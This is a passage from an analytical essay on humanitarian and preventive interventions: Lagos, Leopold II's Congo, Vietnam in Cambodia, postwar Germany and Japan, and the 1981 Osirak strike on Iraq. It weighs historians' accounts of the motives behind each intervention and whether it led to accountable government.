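Historians disagree about how far opposition to slavery explains these events. Smith quotes Ajayi, who called it "at best only a half-truth" that Britain bombarded Lagos because it was a slave depot. Ajayi thought Britain also wanted to control the port's trade and reach the markets of the interior. Robert Gavin went further, arguing that Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary who authorised pressure on Kosoko, saw suppressing the slave trade only as a means of expanding British commerce.

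Smith replies that Africa's share of British trade was too small to explain such a long and expensive effort. He ranks anti-slavery first among the causes of the 1851 attack, which also included the quarrel over the throne and the ambitions of missionaries and merchants. He thinks French activity set the timing of the 1861 annexation but was no more important in itself than the other causes. *Property Rights and Empire Building* (2010) treats changing property rights as a central cause and consequence of the annexation.

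Britain's losses over the whole campaign are good evidence that it was sincere. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives and an average of nearly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Most of the lost income came from lost trade and higher sugar prices, while the navy, the courts and the diplomacy together took only about 0.05% of national income. A government looking for profit would have stopped long before 1867. However, Kaufmann and Pape also describe Lagos as the first of Britain's West African acquisitions with significant economic potential, so the commercial explanation is more plausible there than for the campaign as a whole.

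### What the naval campaign did to the trade

The Royal Navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a summary of research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, or 2.1 million in all, by Kaufmann and Pape's figures. The navy therefore freed roughly one person for every fourteen shipped, though the two counts do not cover exactly the same years. Slavers could often avoid capture by sailing under the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches.

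The large fall in the slave trade came when the importing countries closed their markets. By the middle of the century, nearly 80% of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags. Brazil imposed an effective ban in 1850, after the British navy had been authorised to seize Brazilian slave ships and had done so even in Brazilian waters. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, while Gwee and Tan find that the patrols were at best modestly successful. These findings are compatible because Britain achieved far more by threatening governments that could police their own ports than by catching ships at sea.

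This makes the attack on Lagos look less decisive. Brazil had passed its law the year before, and missionaries had already reported that the price of a slave at Lagos had dropped from $60 to $45. Demand from Cuba then pushed prices up again, so the port was still worth closing, but its largest market was disappearing anyway. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a study of the campaign as a precedent for modern operations, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly, but that the alternatives offer no easy solutions either.

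### The Congo under Leopold II

Leopold II had limited powers as king of the Belgians, and his ministers did not want a colony, so he decided to get one for himself. In 1876 he invited explorers and geographers to Brussels and founded an association whose declared aims included ending the slave trade in central Africa. Arab and Swahili traders based on the east coast were raiding the eastern Congo for slaves and ivory, so he could point to real victims.

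European governments and the United States recognised Leopold's claim to the Congo around the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. No Congolese took part in the conference. In its final act, the powers with territory in the region promised to care for the welfare of its people and help suppress slavery, but they set up no working inspectorate to check whether they did. Leopold became absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory of more than 2.3 million square kilometres that belonged to him, not to Belgium.

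Leopold obtained the means to control the Congo at a second conference, held in Brussels in 1889–90 to act against the African slave trade. The delegates recommended fortified posts and armed expeditions against the slavers. They restricted the sale of modern firearms to Africans across most of the continent but let governments arm their own forces, which gave Leopold an advantage in weapons over anyone in the Congo who might resist him. He also argued that the struggle was expensive, and the powers allowed him to charge import duties that the Berlin agreement had forbidden.

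It is doubtful how much Leopold cared about slavery. In 1887 he made Tippu Tip, the most powerful of the slave and ivory traders, governor of a district in the east. But once the traders became rivals, his army fought them and broke their power between 1892 and 1894. This use of force largely ended the raiding he had promised to stop.

His own state then became the larger danger. It claimed all land it considered vacant, including the forests where wild rubber grew, and officials and private companies set each village a rubber quota. Soldiers held women hostage until the men brought in the rubber. They burned villages and shot people who resisted or fell short. Some officers demanded a severed hand for every cartridge, as proof that the soldiers had not wasted ammunition on hunting, and soldiers sometimes cut hands from living people to make up the number. Nobody had counted the population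 beforehand, so estimates of the population loss vary from about one million people to more than ten million. Disease and hunger caused much of it.

The Congolese had no lawful way to resist this. Belgium's parliament could not control the Free State either, because King Leopold ruled it separately from Belgium. He answered to far fewer people than the consuls in Lagos did.

Missionaries reported the abuses for years before a government acted. In 1903, after a debate in the House of Commons, the British consul Roger Casement travelled up the Congo River and recorded survivors' testimony. Britain published his report in early 1904. E. D. Morel, a former shipping clerk, had already noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition, which suggested that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber. In 1904, he and Casement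 founded the Congo Reform Association with the missionary Henry Grattan Guinness. It held meetings and lobbied politicians in Britain and the United States.

Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry, probably hoping it would clear him. In 1905 it confirmed many of the charges. The Belgian parliament approved a colonial charter in October 1908, and Belgium took over the Congo on 15 November. It also took on the Free State's debts and promised Leopold 50 million francs in recognition of his work. Leopold had the Free State's archives burnt before the handover, and he died the next year without facing a court.

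The takeover made the rulers of the Congo more accountable to Belgians, but not to the Congolese. A minister now answered to parliament, which voted on the colony's budget. Britain withheld recognition of the annexation until 1913, after reforms had dismantled the worst of the rubber system. Officials still forced Congolese farmers to grow crops, and no Congolese voted even in a local election until 1957.

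The reformers stopped Leopold without an invasion. They had witnesses who could travel in the Congo, newspapers he did not control, and a Belgian parliament able to take over the Congo from him. Reformers facing a closed dictatorship might have none of these.

### Cambodia after 1979

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, captured Phnom Penh in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money and forced the population to work in the countryside under armed guard. Out of about eight million people, between 1.5 and 2 million were executed or died of starvation, overwork or untreated disease. The killing had not slowed by 1978, when the leadership purged the eastern part of the country and killed well over 100,000 people there.

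Vietnam had supported the Khmer Rouge before 1975 and did little about their crimes until they began attacking Vietnamese villages. On 25 December 1978 it sent about 150,000 troops into Cambodia, together with Cambodians who had fled the purges. They took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. Vietnam's diplomats told the United Nations that a Cambodian uprising had overthrown the Khmer Rouge, and they defended Vietnam's fighting as a response to the border attacks. They did not claim a right to rescue Cambodians. Unlike NATO in Libya in 2011, Vietnam had no UN mandate to protect civilians.

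Mass killing by the state ended within weeks in most of the country. Hunger continued through 1979, and civil war lasted much longer because the Khmer Rouge regrouped along the Thai border with Chinese weapons. They also kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations, with the support of China, the United States and most of Vietnam's neighbours. In November 1979 the General Assembly voted 91 to 21 to call on foreign troops to leave. Many of the governments that criticised Cambodia's new rulers therefore helped the Khmer Rouge survive.

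Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia until September 1989, and Vietnam governed through a single communist party. Pen Sovan's career shows that Vietnam could remove a Cambodian leader. He became prime minister in 1981 and showed some independence from his Vietnamese advisers. Within months he was arrested, and he spent the next ten years in detention in Vietnam. Hun Sen, a former Khmer Rouge commander who had fled to Vietnam in 1977, became prime minister in 1985.

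The warring parties signed a peace agreement in Paris in 1991. The United Nations sent more than 20,000 soldiers, police officers and civilian staff, and gave them authority over the ministries that mattered most to a fair election, including defence, finance and public security. In practice, Hun Sen's Cambodian People's Party kept control of the army, the police and most local officials. About nine in ten registered voters took part in the May 1993 election. The royalist party, FUNCINPEC, won 58 of the 120 seats, and the Cambodian People's Party won 51.

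Hun Sen's party disputed the result, and some of its leaders threatened to break away with the eastern provinces. The compromise gave Cambodia two prime ministers, the royalist Prince Norodom Ranariddh and Hun Sen. In July 1997 Hun Sen's forces drove Ranariddh's out of the capital and killed dozens of his supporters after capturing them. In 2017 the Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and in 2018 the ruling party won every seat in the National Assembly. After 38 years as prime minister, Hun Sen handed the post to his son in 2023 and remained leader of the party.

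A court backed by the United Nations convicted three senior Khmer Rouge figures. It could try only crimes committed between 17 April 1975 and 6 January 1979, the day before Phnom Penh fell, so it could not try anyone for acts committed under the government that followed.

Even with that aftermath, the case for the invasion is strong. If 1.7 million people died in 45 months of Khmer Rouge rule, about 38,000 died each month on average. Even at a tenth of that rate, the regime would have killed more than 45,000 people a year had it survived. The catastrophe was already happening, so Vietnam did not have to predict it, and nobody else was preparing to stop it. Pol Pot's government was so unaccountable that the decision rule's chance of unaccountable rule without force (q0) was close to 100%, and the invasion could hardly make that outcome more likely. The invasion was therefore justified under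 the rule if it prevented more harm than it directly caused, which it very probably did, even allowing for a decade of war.

This argument justifies the overthrow better than it justifies ten years of occupation. Vietnam could have allowed competing parties, or offered earlier to leave under international supervision. Vietnam's defenders answer that the Khmer Rouge would have returned if Vietnamese troops had left in 1980. The Khmer Rouge had Chinese arms and bases on the Thai border, so this might have happened. That danger explains why the troops stayed, but not why Vietnam had to imprison Pen Sovan.

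### What separates the three cases

Britain's motives were probably the most sincere and Leopold's the least, while Vietnam acted mainly for its own security. But sincerity did not determine who stopped the harm. Kaufmann and Pape write that "no one did anything to save Cambodia", which makes sense only if Vietnam is excluded for not acting on principle. Yet Vietnam ended the killing faster than Britain ended the slave trade. Leopold also defeated the slave traders he had promised to fight, then did at least as much harm himself. An intervener's need for money and labour from the territory may be a better guide to how it will govern than its hatred of the evil it attacks.

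Curbing the harm did not lead to accountable government in any of the three cases. Lagos became a colony, the Congo passed from a king to a colonial ministry, and Cambodia held one competitive election, whose result the ruling party was later able to undo. The people who had been harmed gained no lasting power to remove their new rulers.

Outside scrutiny made a difference when the observers could withhold something the rulers needed. Missionaries forwarded the Lagos chiefs' protests to the Foreign Office, but the British government had ordered the annexation itself and had no reason to give way. Belgium wanted British recognition of its title to the Congo, which Britain withheld for five years. After the 1997 coup in Cambodia, several governments suspended aid, the regional association ASEAN postponed the country's membership, and the United Nations left Cambodia's seat empty. Hun Sen held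 an election the following year and won it amid complaints of intimidation and fraud. By the spring of 1999 Cambodia had the seat and the membership, and much of the aid had resumed.

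## Germany and Japan after 1945

Advocates of the aftermath claim cite West Germany and Japan more than any other cases, and American officials cited them again before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Foreign armies overthrew the German and Japanese governments, ran both countries for years, and left behind parliaments, courts and free elections that have lasted. The necessity claim was also strong, since both regimes had started wars of conquest and Germany was murdering Europe's Jews. But the same victory put eastern Germany under Soviet control, where one-party rule lasted until 1989.

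### The western zones of Germany

Germany surrendered unconditionally on 7–8 May 1945. On 5 June the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union took over all the powers of the German state, including those of its town councils, and each governed a zone. *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), a RAND study of seven American-led operations, counts 1,622,000 American soldiers in Germany on the day the fighting ended. About 16 million Germans lived in the American zone, roughly ten for every soldier. By the end of 1946 only about 200,000 soldiers remained, because American voters wanted the troops home. A police-style force of some 31,000 patrolled the zone and trained German police. Planners had expected guerrilla attacks, but no serious resistance appeared.

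The occupiers dissolved the German armed forces and the Nazi Party. An international court at Nuremberg tried 21 leading Nazis in person between November 1945 and October 1946. It acquitted three, imprisoned seven and sentenced eleven to death. In their zone, the Americans also removed most schoolteachers and gave newspaper licences to people with anti-Nazi records.

The Western powers returned authority to Germans from the local level up. In the American zone, military officers appointed state governments in autumn 1945, and small communities elected councils in January 1946. Larger towns voted a few months later. The British and French were slower to hold local elections. Delegates chosen by the state parliaments then wrote a national constitution, the Basic Law, which the military governors approved in May 1949. In August, West Germans elected a national parliament, which chose Konrad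 Adenauer as chancellor in September. Three Allied high commissioners kept the final say until 1955, when West Germany regained most of its sovereignty and joined NATO.

Dobbins and colleagues recommend holding local elections first, so that new politicians can gain experience and parties can find supporters before competing for national power. In Bosnia, early national elections strengthened the nationalist parties that had led the country into civil war.

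### Japan

Japan formally surrendered on 2 September 1945. An American general, Douglas MacArthur, received supreme authority and was ordered not to discuss its limits with the Japanese. In practice he governed through Japanese ministries, since few Americans knew the language. His civilian headquarters never had more than about 3,500 staff. The United States had 354,675 troops in Japan at the end of 1945, about one for every 200 Japanese. The Japanese army and navy ministries demobilised their own men.

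In October 1945 MacArthur ordered the Japanese government to free political prisoners and lift restrictions on speech and assembly. The cabinet resigned rather than obey, and its successor complied. Women gained the vote in December. On 10 April 1946 voters elected a new lower house with 39 women among its 466 members, though conservatives kept control of the government.

MacArthur had meanwhile rejected the cabinet's proposals for a revised constitution. On 3 February 1946 he told his own staff to write one, which they did in less than two weeks. Under the old constitution the emperor appointed the prime minister, and the armed forces were not legally subject to civilian control. The American draft reduced the emperor to a symbol, made the cabinet answerable to parliament, gave women equal rights and renounced war. MacArthur presented it to the public as the work of the Japanese government.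 The newly elected parliament debated it and passed it with some changes, and Japan has never amended it since. *Occupation and Reconstruction of Japan, 1945–52*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian, nevertheless describes the constitution as "essentially dictated" by Allied advisers.

In April 1947 the Socialists became the largest party in Japan's parliament, and their leader replaced the conservative prime minister. Japanese voters had changed their government peacefully less than two years after the surrender, although MacArthur could overrule any government they chose and they could not remove him. President Harry Truman dismissed him in April 1951 after they disagreed over the Korean War. Japan regained its sovereignty a year later, and the United States kept military bases there.

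The occupation also redistributed farmland. A law of October 1946 made absentee landlords sell their land to the state, which resold it to tenants, who paid in instalments. The share of farmland worked by its owners rose from 54% in 1947 to 90% in 1950. Dobbins and colleagues report that the reform is still widely seen as the most important reason the villages stayed calm.

Germany and Japan received less aid than the Marshall Plan's reputation suggests. In the first two years after the war, Germany received $11.6 billion and Japan $4.1 billion, in 2001 prices. Japan received less per head than Haiti did in the 1990s. Edelstein (2004) notes in *Occupational Hazards* that Japan paid twice as much in occupation costs as it received in American aid. The Marshall Plan began only in 1948, after western Germany had held local and state elections.

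### The Soviet zone

The Soviet Union fought the same enemy as the Western powers and condemned the same crimes. Its judges sat at Nuremberg, and at the Potsdam conference it joined the other powers in promising to allow democratic parties throughout Germany. It had already licensed parties in its own zone in June 1945, before the Western powers did in theirs.

Those parties soon lost their independence. In April 1946, under Soviet pressure, the zone's Social Democrats merged with the Communists to form the Socialist Unity Party. Social Democrats in the western sectors of Berlin had been able to vote on the plan, and 82% of those who voted rejected an immediate merger. That October all of Berlin elected a city assembly, and the new party won only about a fifth of the vote. It did better in the rest of the Soviet zone, where the authorities hampered its rivals, but fell just short of a majority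 in every state. By 1950 East German voters had a single list of candidates to approve, and the official result was 99.7% in favour.

The Soviet authorities also used denazification, the removal of Nazis from public life, against people who were not Nazis. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, report that it served to drive out critics of communist rule. All the ministers in the Soviet zone's early governments who belonged to the Christian Democratic Union, Adenauer's party, resigned, some because they were forced to, and moved west. In 1945, Germans in both halves of the country had no control over whether a purge would clear the way for free elections or remove the people who might win them.

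The occupiers' own institutions probably mattered. American and British commanders answered to elected governments, whose voters disliked paying for the occupation and wanted their soldiers home. Handing work to elected Germans helped reduce both the expense and the number of soldiers needed. Soviet leaders did not have to win competitive elections. After a German invasion that had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, they wanted reparations and a government in Berlin that would never turn against them, and a freely elected government might have refused both.

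But occupation by a democracy is not enough to produce accountable government. The United States also occupied southern Korea from 1945 to 1948, and Syngman Rhee, who then became president, ruled more and more harshly until protests drove him out in 1960. Edelstein contrasts the Koreans with the Japanese, who had lost a war and needed help to rebuild. Korea had suffered little damage and had just escaped Japanese rule, so its people wanted independence and saw no need for another foreign army.

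### How far the two Germanies can be compared

Becker and colleagues show that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed before the country was divided. This matters because researchers often treat the division as a natural experiment that sorted similar people into two groups, much as a randomised trial would. The Allies drew the border along the boundaries of old states and provinces. In the 1925 census, the share of blue-collar workers was 11.8 percentage points higher in the counties of the future East Germany than in those of the future West. In the December 1924 election, left-wing parties took 40.6% of the vote in the future East and 25.4% in the future West.

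The occupation widened the gap between East and West Germany. Reparations cost the East 1,065 Reichsmarks per head and the West 23. Between 1945 and 1961, about a fifth of the East's population moved west. Those who left were more likely than other West Germans to be self-employed or to have more than basic schooling, and they probably liked communism less than those who stayed. These differences make it hard to say how much of the later gap in incomes or attitudes was due to communism.

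Earlier differences between the East and West German populations are a poor explanation for one-party rule in the East. Even in the future East Germany, only about one in ten voters chose the Communists in 1924. Most left-wing voters backed the Social Democrats, whose party the Soviet authorities later eliminated there through a forced merger with the Communists. Departures from East Germany removed many potential opponents, but people were partly fleeing a system already in place. The best evidence that Soviet decisions mattered is the record of those decisions, above all the forced merger and the end of contested elections. That evidence holds even if the two populations differed.

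### Rival explanations

Before 1933 Germans had elected parliaments, modern industry and trained officials. This was as true of Leipzig in the Soviet zone as of Munich in the American one, so it cannot explain why the zones diverged. But it can help to explain why the Western occupation worked once the occupiers allowed Germans to organise. Adenauer had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933, and the Social Democrats were reviving a nineteenth-century party that no foreign army could have created in four years.

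Japan had a weaker tradition of representative government to revive than Germany. All men over 25 had been able to vote since 1925, but generals, officials and courtiers could outmanoeuvre the parties in parliament. If accountable government after the war required earlier experience of representative government, Japan's limited experience was enough.

Dobbins and colleagues doubt that wealth was decisive. The main political reforms were in place by 1947, when both countries were still poor, and Japanese incomes did not pass their pre-war level until 1956. In their view, prosperity came later and helped to win support for the new system. Their evidence counts against the idea that a country must be rich at the moment of reform. It is weaker evidence against the idea that being an industrial society matters, because bombing destroyed houses and factories but the survivors kept their technical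 skills and literacy. The statistical link between wealth and successful reform may partly reflect these skills.

A working civil service made the occupations easier to run. Japanese ministries distributed food and carried out reforms with little foreign help. In western Germany, the victors had abolished the central government but still had to rely on experienced local officials. But an efficient civil service can serve a dictator just as well. Japan's civil service emerged from the occupation stronger than before, and voters had no direct say over who ran it.

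Edelstein gives more weight to the Soviet threat. He examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and judged seven successful, six of them dating from the end of the Second World War. He argues that an occupation must last a long time to succeed, and that people tolerate a long one if they need help to rebuild, fear the same enemy as the occupier and believe the occupier will eventually leave. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949, recalled that Americans could do no wrong in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, but met more criticism elsewhere.

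Edelstein counts an occupation as a success if the occupier secured its interests at an acceptable cost, which can happen without accountable government. The timing also fits poorly with any claim that the Soviet threat produced democracy, because German towns elected councils and MacArthur's staff drafted Japan's constitution in early 1946, before the Cold War came to dominate American policy. The threat better explains why the United States stayed and why most Germans and Japanese let it. Southern Korea faced a communist threat too, and Rhee used it to justify repression.

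Dobbins and colleagues argue that the most important factor an intervener can control is its own effort, measured in time, troops and money. They set five years as the minimum for a lasting transition to democracy. Japan only partly fits this account, because the occupation was long but used few troops and little money per head. American troops occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934, an effort Edelstein counts as a failure, and Soviet and then Russian troops stayed in eastern Germany until 1994. A long occupation gives the occupier time to achieve its aims, whether or not they include democracy.

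Both populations were also exhausted. Japan had lost 3 to 4% of its people, and bombing had left nearly 9 million homeless. Dobbins and colleagues observe that the quicker and less bloody a victory is, the harder it can be to keep order afterwards. Planners of a brief, precise operation today cannot count on the same submission from the population. The direct cost of force (C in the decision rule) was enormous. The Allies accepted it to win a war that their enemies had started, and establishing democracy would not have justified it on its own.

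### Abandoned purges and the reverse course

The Western purges were much less thorough than planned. In the American zone, the denazification law made 3,623,112 people liable to charges. German-run tribunals tried 887,252 of them and found 117,523 guilty to some degree, mostly in the lower categories. The occupiers lacked the staff to do more and needed experienced officials, whatever their past. Dobbins and colleagues think the milder policy led Germans to reject Nazism more completely in the long run. That is plausible, but in the meantime the victims of those officials had to live under them.

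In Japan the purge removed 210,000 people from public life. Four-fifths of them were military officers, and only 1,809 were bureaucrats. By 1951 most of those purged had regained their political rights. Emperor Hirohito, in whose name Japan had fought, never stood trial because MacArthur wanted to use the emperor's authority to keep the country obedient. Nobusuke Kishi, a minister in the wartime cabinet, spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal and became prime minister in 1957.

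American priorities changed as well. Japanese workers had won the right to strike in December 1945, but when government unions called a general strike for 1 February 1947, MacArthur made them cancel it. This is often taken as the start of the "reverse course", in which the Americans put economic recovery and anti-communism ahead of reform. The occupiers broke up 83 of the conglomerates that had dominated the economy but abandoned action against about 1,200 other companies. After the Korean War began in 1950, they had Japan create a paramilitary police reserve of up to 75,000 men, even though its constitution renounced war.

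Historians disagree about how much the reverse course damaged Japanese democracy. Many think it obstructed real democracy, according to the University of Pittsburgh's history of the occupation. *The New Balance in Asia* says the government undid some reforms but left their essence intact. For accountable government, the milder judgement seems closer to the truth, because elections, courts and a free press survived, and voters could remove their rulers. However, conservatives governed almost without a break until 1993, and the State Department has acknowledged that the CIA secretly funded some of their politicians from 1958.

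West Germany showed clearer evidence of accountable government in 1961, when its Constitutional Court stopped Adenauer from setting up a television channel under federal control. After the 1969 election, a Social Democrat became chancellor for the first time since the war, and the Christian Democrats gave up office peacefully.

### Restored democracies

The Allies had an easier task elsewhere in Western Europe, because the countries they freed from German occupation already had parties, courts and electoral rules to go back to. The Dutch, Belgian and Norwegian governments had spent the war in exile in London and returned to countries that still recognised their constitutions. In France, the Americans had prepared to govern liberated areas through military officers, but Charles de Gaulle's provisional government installed its own officials first.

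Downes therefore treats restoring an earlier regime as a separate type of regime change, as Ray notes in his review. The postwar governments of Japan and West Germany were closer to new regimes, though even West Germany revived much of what the Nazis had destroyed.

Democracy could be restored even where Soviet troops were present. Austria, which the four powers also divided into zones, brought back its pre-war democratic constitution and elected one parliament for the whole country in November 1945. The Communists won four of its 165 seats. The Soviet Union accepted the result and withdrew its troops in 1955 in return for Austrian neutrality. Czechoslovakia also restored its democracy in 1945, but the Communists seized full power in February 1948. The Soviet Union had the same one-party system in all these cases, so its aims in each country and the strength of local communists must also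 have mattered.

American aims varied too, even within Japan. The United States kept control of Okinawa, the site of major bases, until 1972, twenty years after the rest of the country regained sovereignty. Okinawans elected local politicians, but American officials could overrule them. In December 1956 voters in Naha, the capital, elected Kamejiro Senaga, who opposed the bases, as mayor. Within a year the American authorities changed the law to remove him and bar him from standing again.

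## Iraq: the 1981 reactor strike and the 2003 invasion

Iraq was the target of two major preventive attacks. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad but left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 an American-led coalition overthrew him. Its main justification was that he had kept or rebuilt weapons the United Nations had banned. American officials planning the invasion compared Iraq with postwar Germany and Japan. The reactor strike is evidence on whether force can stop a technical programme, and the invasion shows what happened when an intervener removed the regime behind one.

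### What the reactor could do

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight nuclear warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak, and a small training reactor. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Hussein, then vice-president, said in September 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

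Plutonium forms when uranium-238, the most common kind of uranium, absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Osirak's fuel contained little uranium-238, because France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235. To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to load extra uranium into the core or pack it around the outside, leave it there to absorb neutrons, and extract the plutonium chemically. Light-water reactors such as Osirak have few neutrons to spare, so they make plutonium slowly. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Dan Reiter, who co-wrote the civil war study discussed earlier, collects estimates of Osirak's yearly plutonium output and writes that even the most compact bomb needs 5 kilograms.

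| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 1¼ years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |

These figures apply only if nobody stopped the work. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were due to work there until 1989 and file daily reports, and France could shut the reactor down by withholding fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, warned that Iraq could keep inspectors out on a pretext, as it did for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

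Israel's government was therefore right about Hussein's ambition but probably wrong about the reactor. The most convincing account of Osirak's purpose comes from Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi nuclear scientists after 2003. She concludes in a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how its scientists would have needed if Iraq later acquired an uninspected reactor better suited to making plutonium.

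### The attack

Israel first tried to stop the project by other means, without success. It asked France to cancel the sale and leaked warnings to the press. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor cores awaiting shipment in a French port, and were probably also behind the killing of three scientists who worked for the Iraqi programme.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin proposed an air strike to his security cabinet in October 1980. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb at all. Begin answered that there would never be another Holocaust, and nobody dared to oppose him openly. He also wanted to attack before the reactor started up, to avoid spreading radioactive material, which meant attacking before anyone could see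 how Iraq would use it.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in less than two minutes. They killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. Israel has never opened its Dimona reactor to inspection, and the reactor is widely believed to have supplied plutonium for an Israeli nuclear arsenal.

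Israeli voters re-elected Begin three weeks after the strike. He was therefore accountable for it to the people it was meant to protect, though they had little reason to examine its effects on Iraq. The raid also became a precedent, and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007. *The Begin Doctrine* (Yadlin, 2018) describes Israel's unofficial policy, named after Begin, of trying to stop states that call for its destruction from acquiring nuclear weapons.

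### What Iraq did next

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Iraq's nuclear programme lacked direction before the raid. Hussein had imprisoned two of his senior scientists, including the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, and the war with Iran was using up the country's money. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the strike set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

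Hussein had Jafar back at work by September 1981 and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The figures are rough, and much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from former Iraqi scientists whose memoirs contradict one another. Part of the growth must reflect the switch to enriching uranium, which takes a large industrial effort. Even so, Hussein would not have paid for this expansion if he had lost interest in the bomb.

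Iraq also hid its nuclear work after the strike. France had watched the old programme every day, but no foreign government had similar access to the new one. Jafar persuaded Hussein to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed while Iraq built other facilities they didn't know about. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants.

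On 17 August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid was a temporary setback and might have increased Iraq's interest in a nuclear weapon. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) describes this assessment as an accurate forecast of the years of evasion that followed.

### Did the strike buy decisive time?

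Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that Begin's critics were right to expect Iraq to try again, but that the strike delayed Iraq's program until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Bill Clinton called the raid a really good thing in retrospect. Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful case, arguing that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which presented technical problems it could not solve in time.

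Reiter disputes this on several points. Tamsett put Osirak's plutonium capacity at 25 kilograms a year, three times Israel's own estimate. Iraq was also making progress with uranium enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms, and planned to build a thousand more. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Iraqi engineers had still not solved basic problems of bomb design in 1991, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb as much as a uranium one.

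Reiter's case also has a gap, because Hussein might have started a secret programme even if inspectors had prevented Iraq from misusing Osirak. Reiter accepts this but thinks the raid probably made Hussein start sooner. If Hussein would otherwise have waited until 1985, the strike gave the secret programme a four-year head start, but if he would have begun in 1982, it destroyed a reactor and barely sped up the programme. Documents cannot show when he would have started without the raid. Braut-Hegghammer later suggested other reasons why Iraq had no bomb. According to VCDNP, a Vienna research centre, she argues in her book on Iraq and Libya that Hussein never made the bomb his top priority, and she stresses the weakness of the state that had to build it.

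Any delay the strike caused was valuable only because Hussein later invaded Kuwait, which Begin could not have foreseen. According to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons*, Hussein invaded at a sensitive moment for the nuclear programme, apparently because of Iraq's economic troubles. If he had waited a few years, he might have had a bomb first.

### How the programme ended

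After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash effort to make one bomb from its research reactors' enriched uranium fuel, including the fuel France had delivered in 1980. The 1981 raid had destroyed the reactor but not this fuel. Iraqi scientists thought the work would take until 1992, according to Fanack, an online reference work on the Middle East, but American-led forces began bombing Iraq in January 1991.

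Those forces missed large parts of the enrichment programme because their planners did not know those parts existed. Inspectors found and dismantled the rest. The Security Council had made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and Iraq could not sell its oil freely until it complied. The inspectors therefore depended on coercion too, and the sanctions that backed them impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade. But unlike pilots, inspectors could interview scientists, read documents and return to the same building.

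Iraq's response to the 1981 raid shows that a strike can make a programme more secret and more urgent even when every bomb hits its target. This does not always happen. Syria did not rebuild the reactor it lost in 2007, which the Arms Control Association article attributes to Syria's lack of scientific capacity. Braut-Hegghammer expects strikes to work best against states that have barely begun, which may find it too expensive to start again. They are most likely to backfire against states that already know how to make nuclear fuel, such as Iran. Much depends on whether the knowledge survives the attack. In Iraq the strike left most of the scientists alive, and Hussein had imprisoned the best of them.

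### The weapons that were not there

The inspectors' discoveries in 1991 shocked Western intelligence agencies, which had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programs. A decade later, many analysts were determined not to repeat that mistake. UN inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, so the analysts had little new evidence to correct an overestimate.

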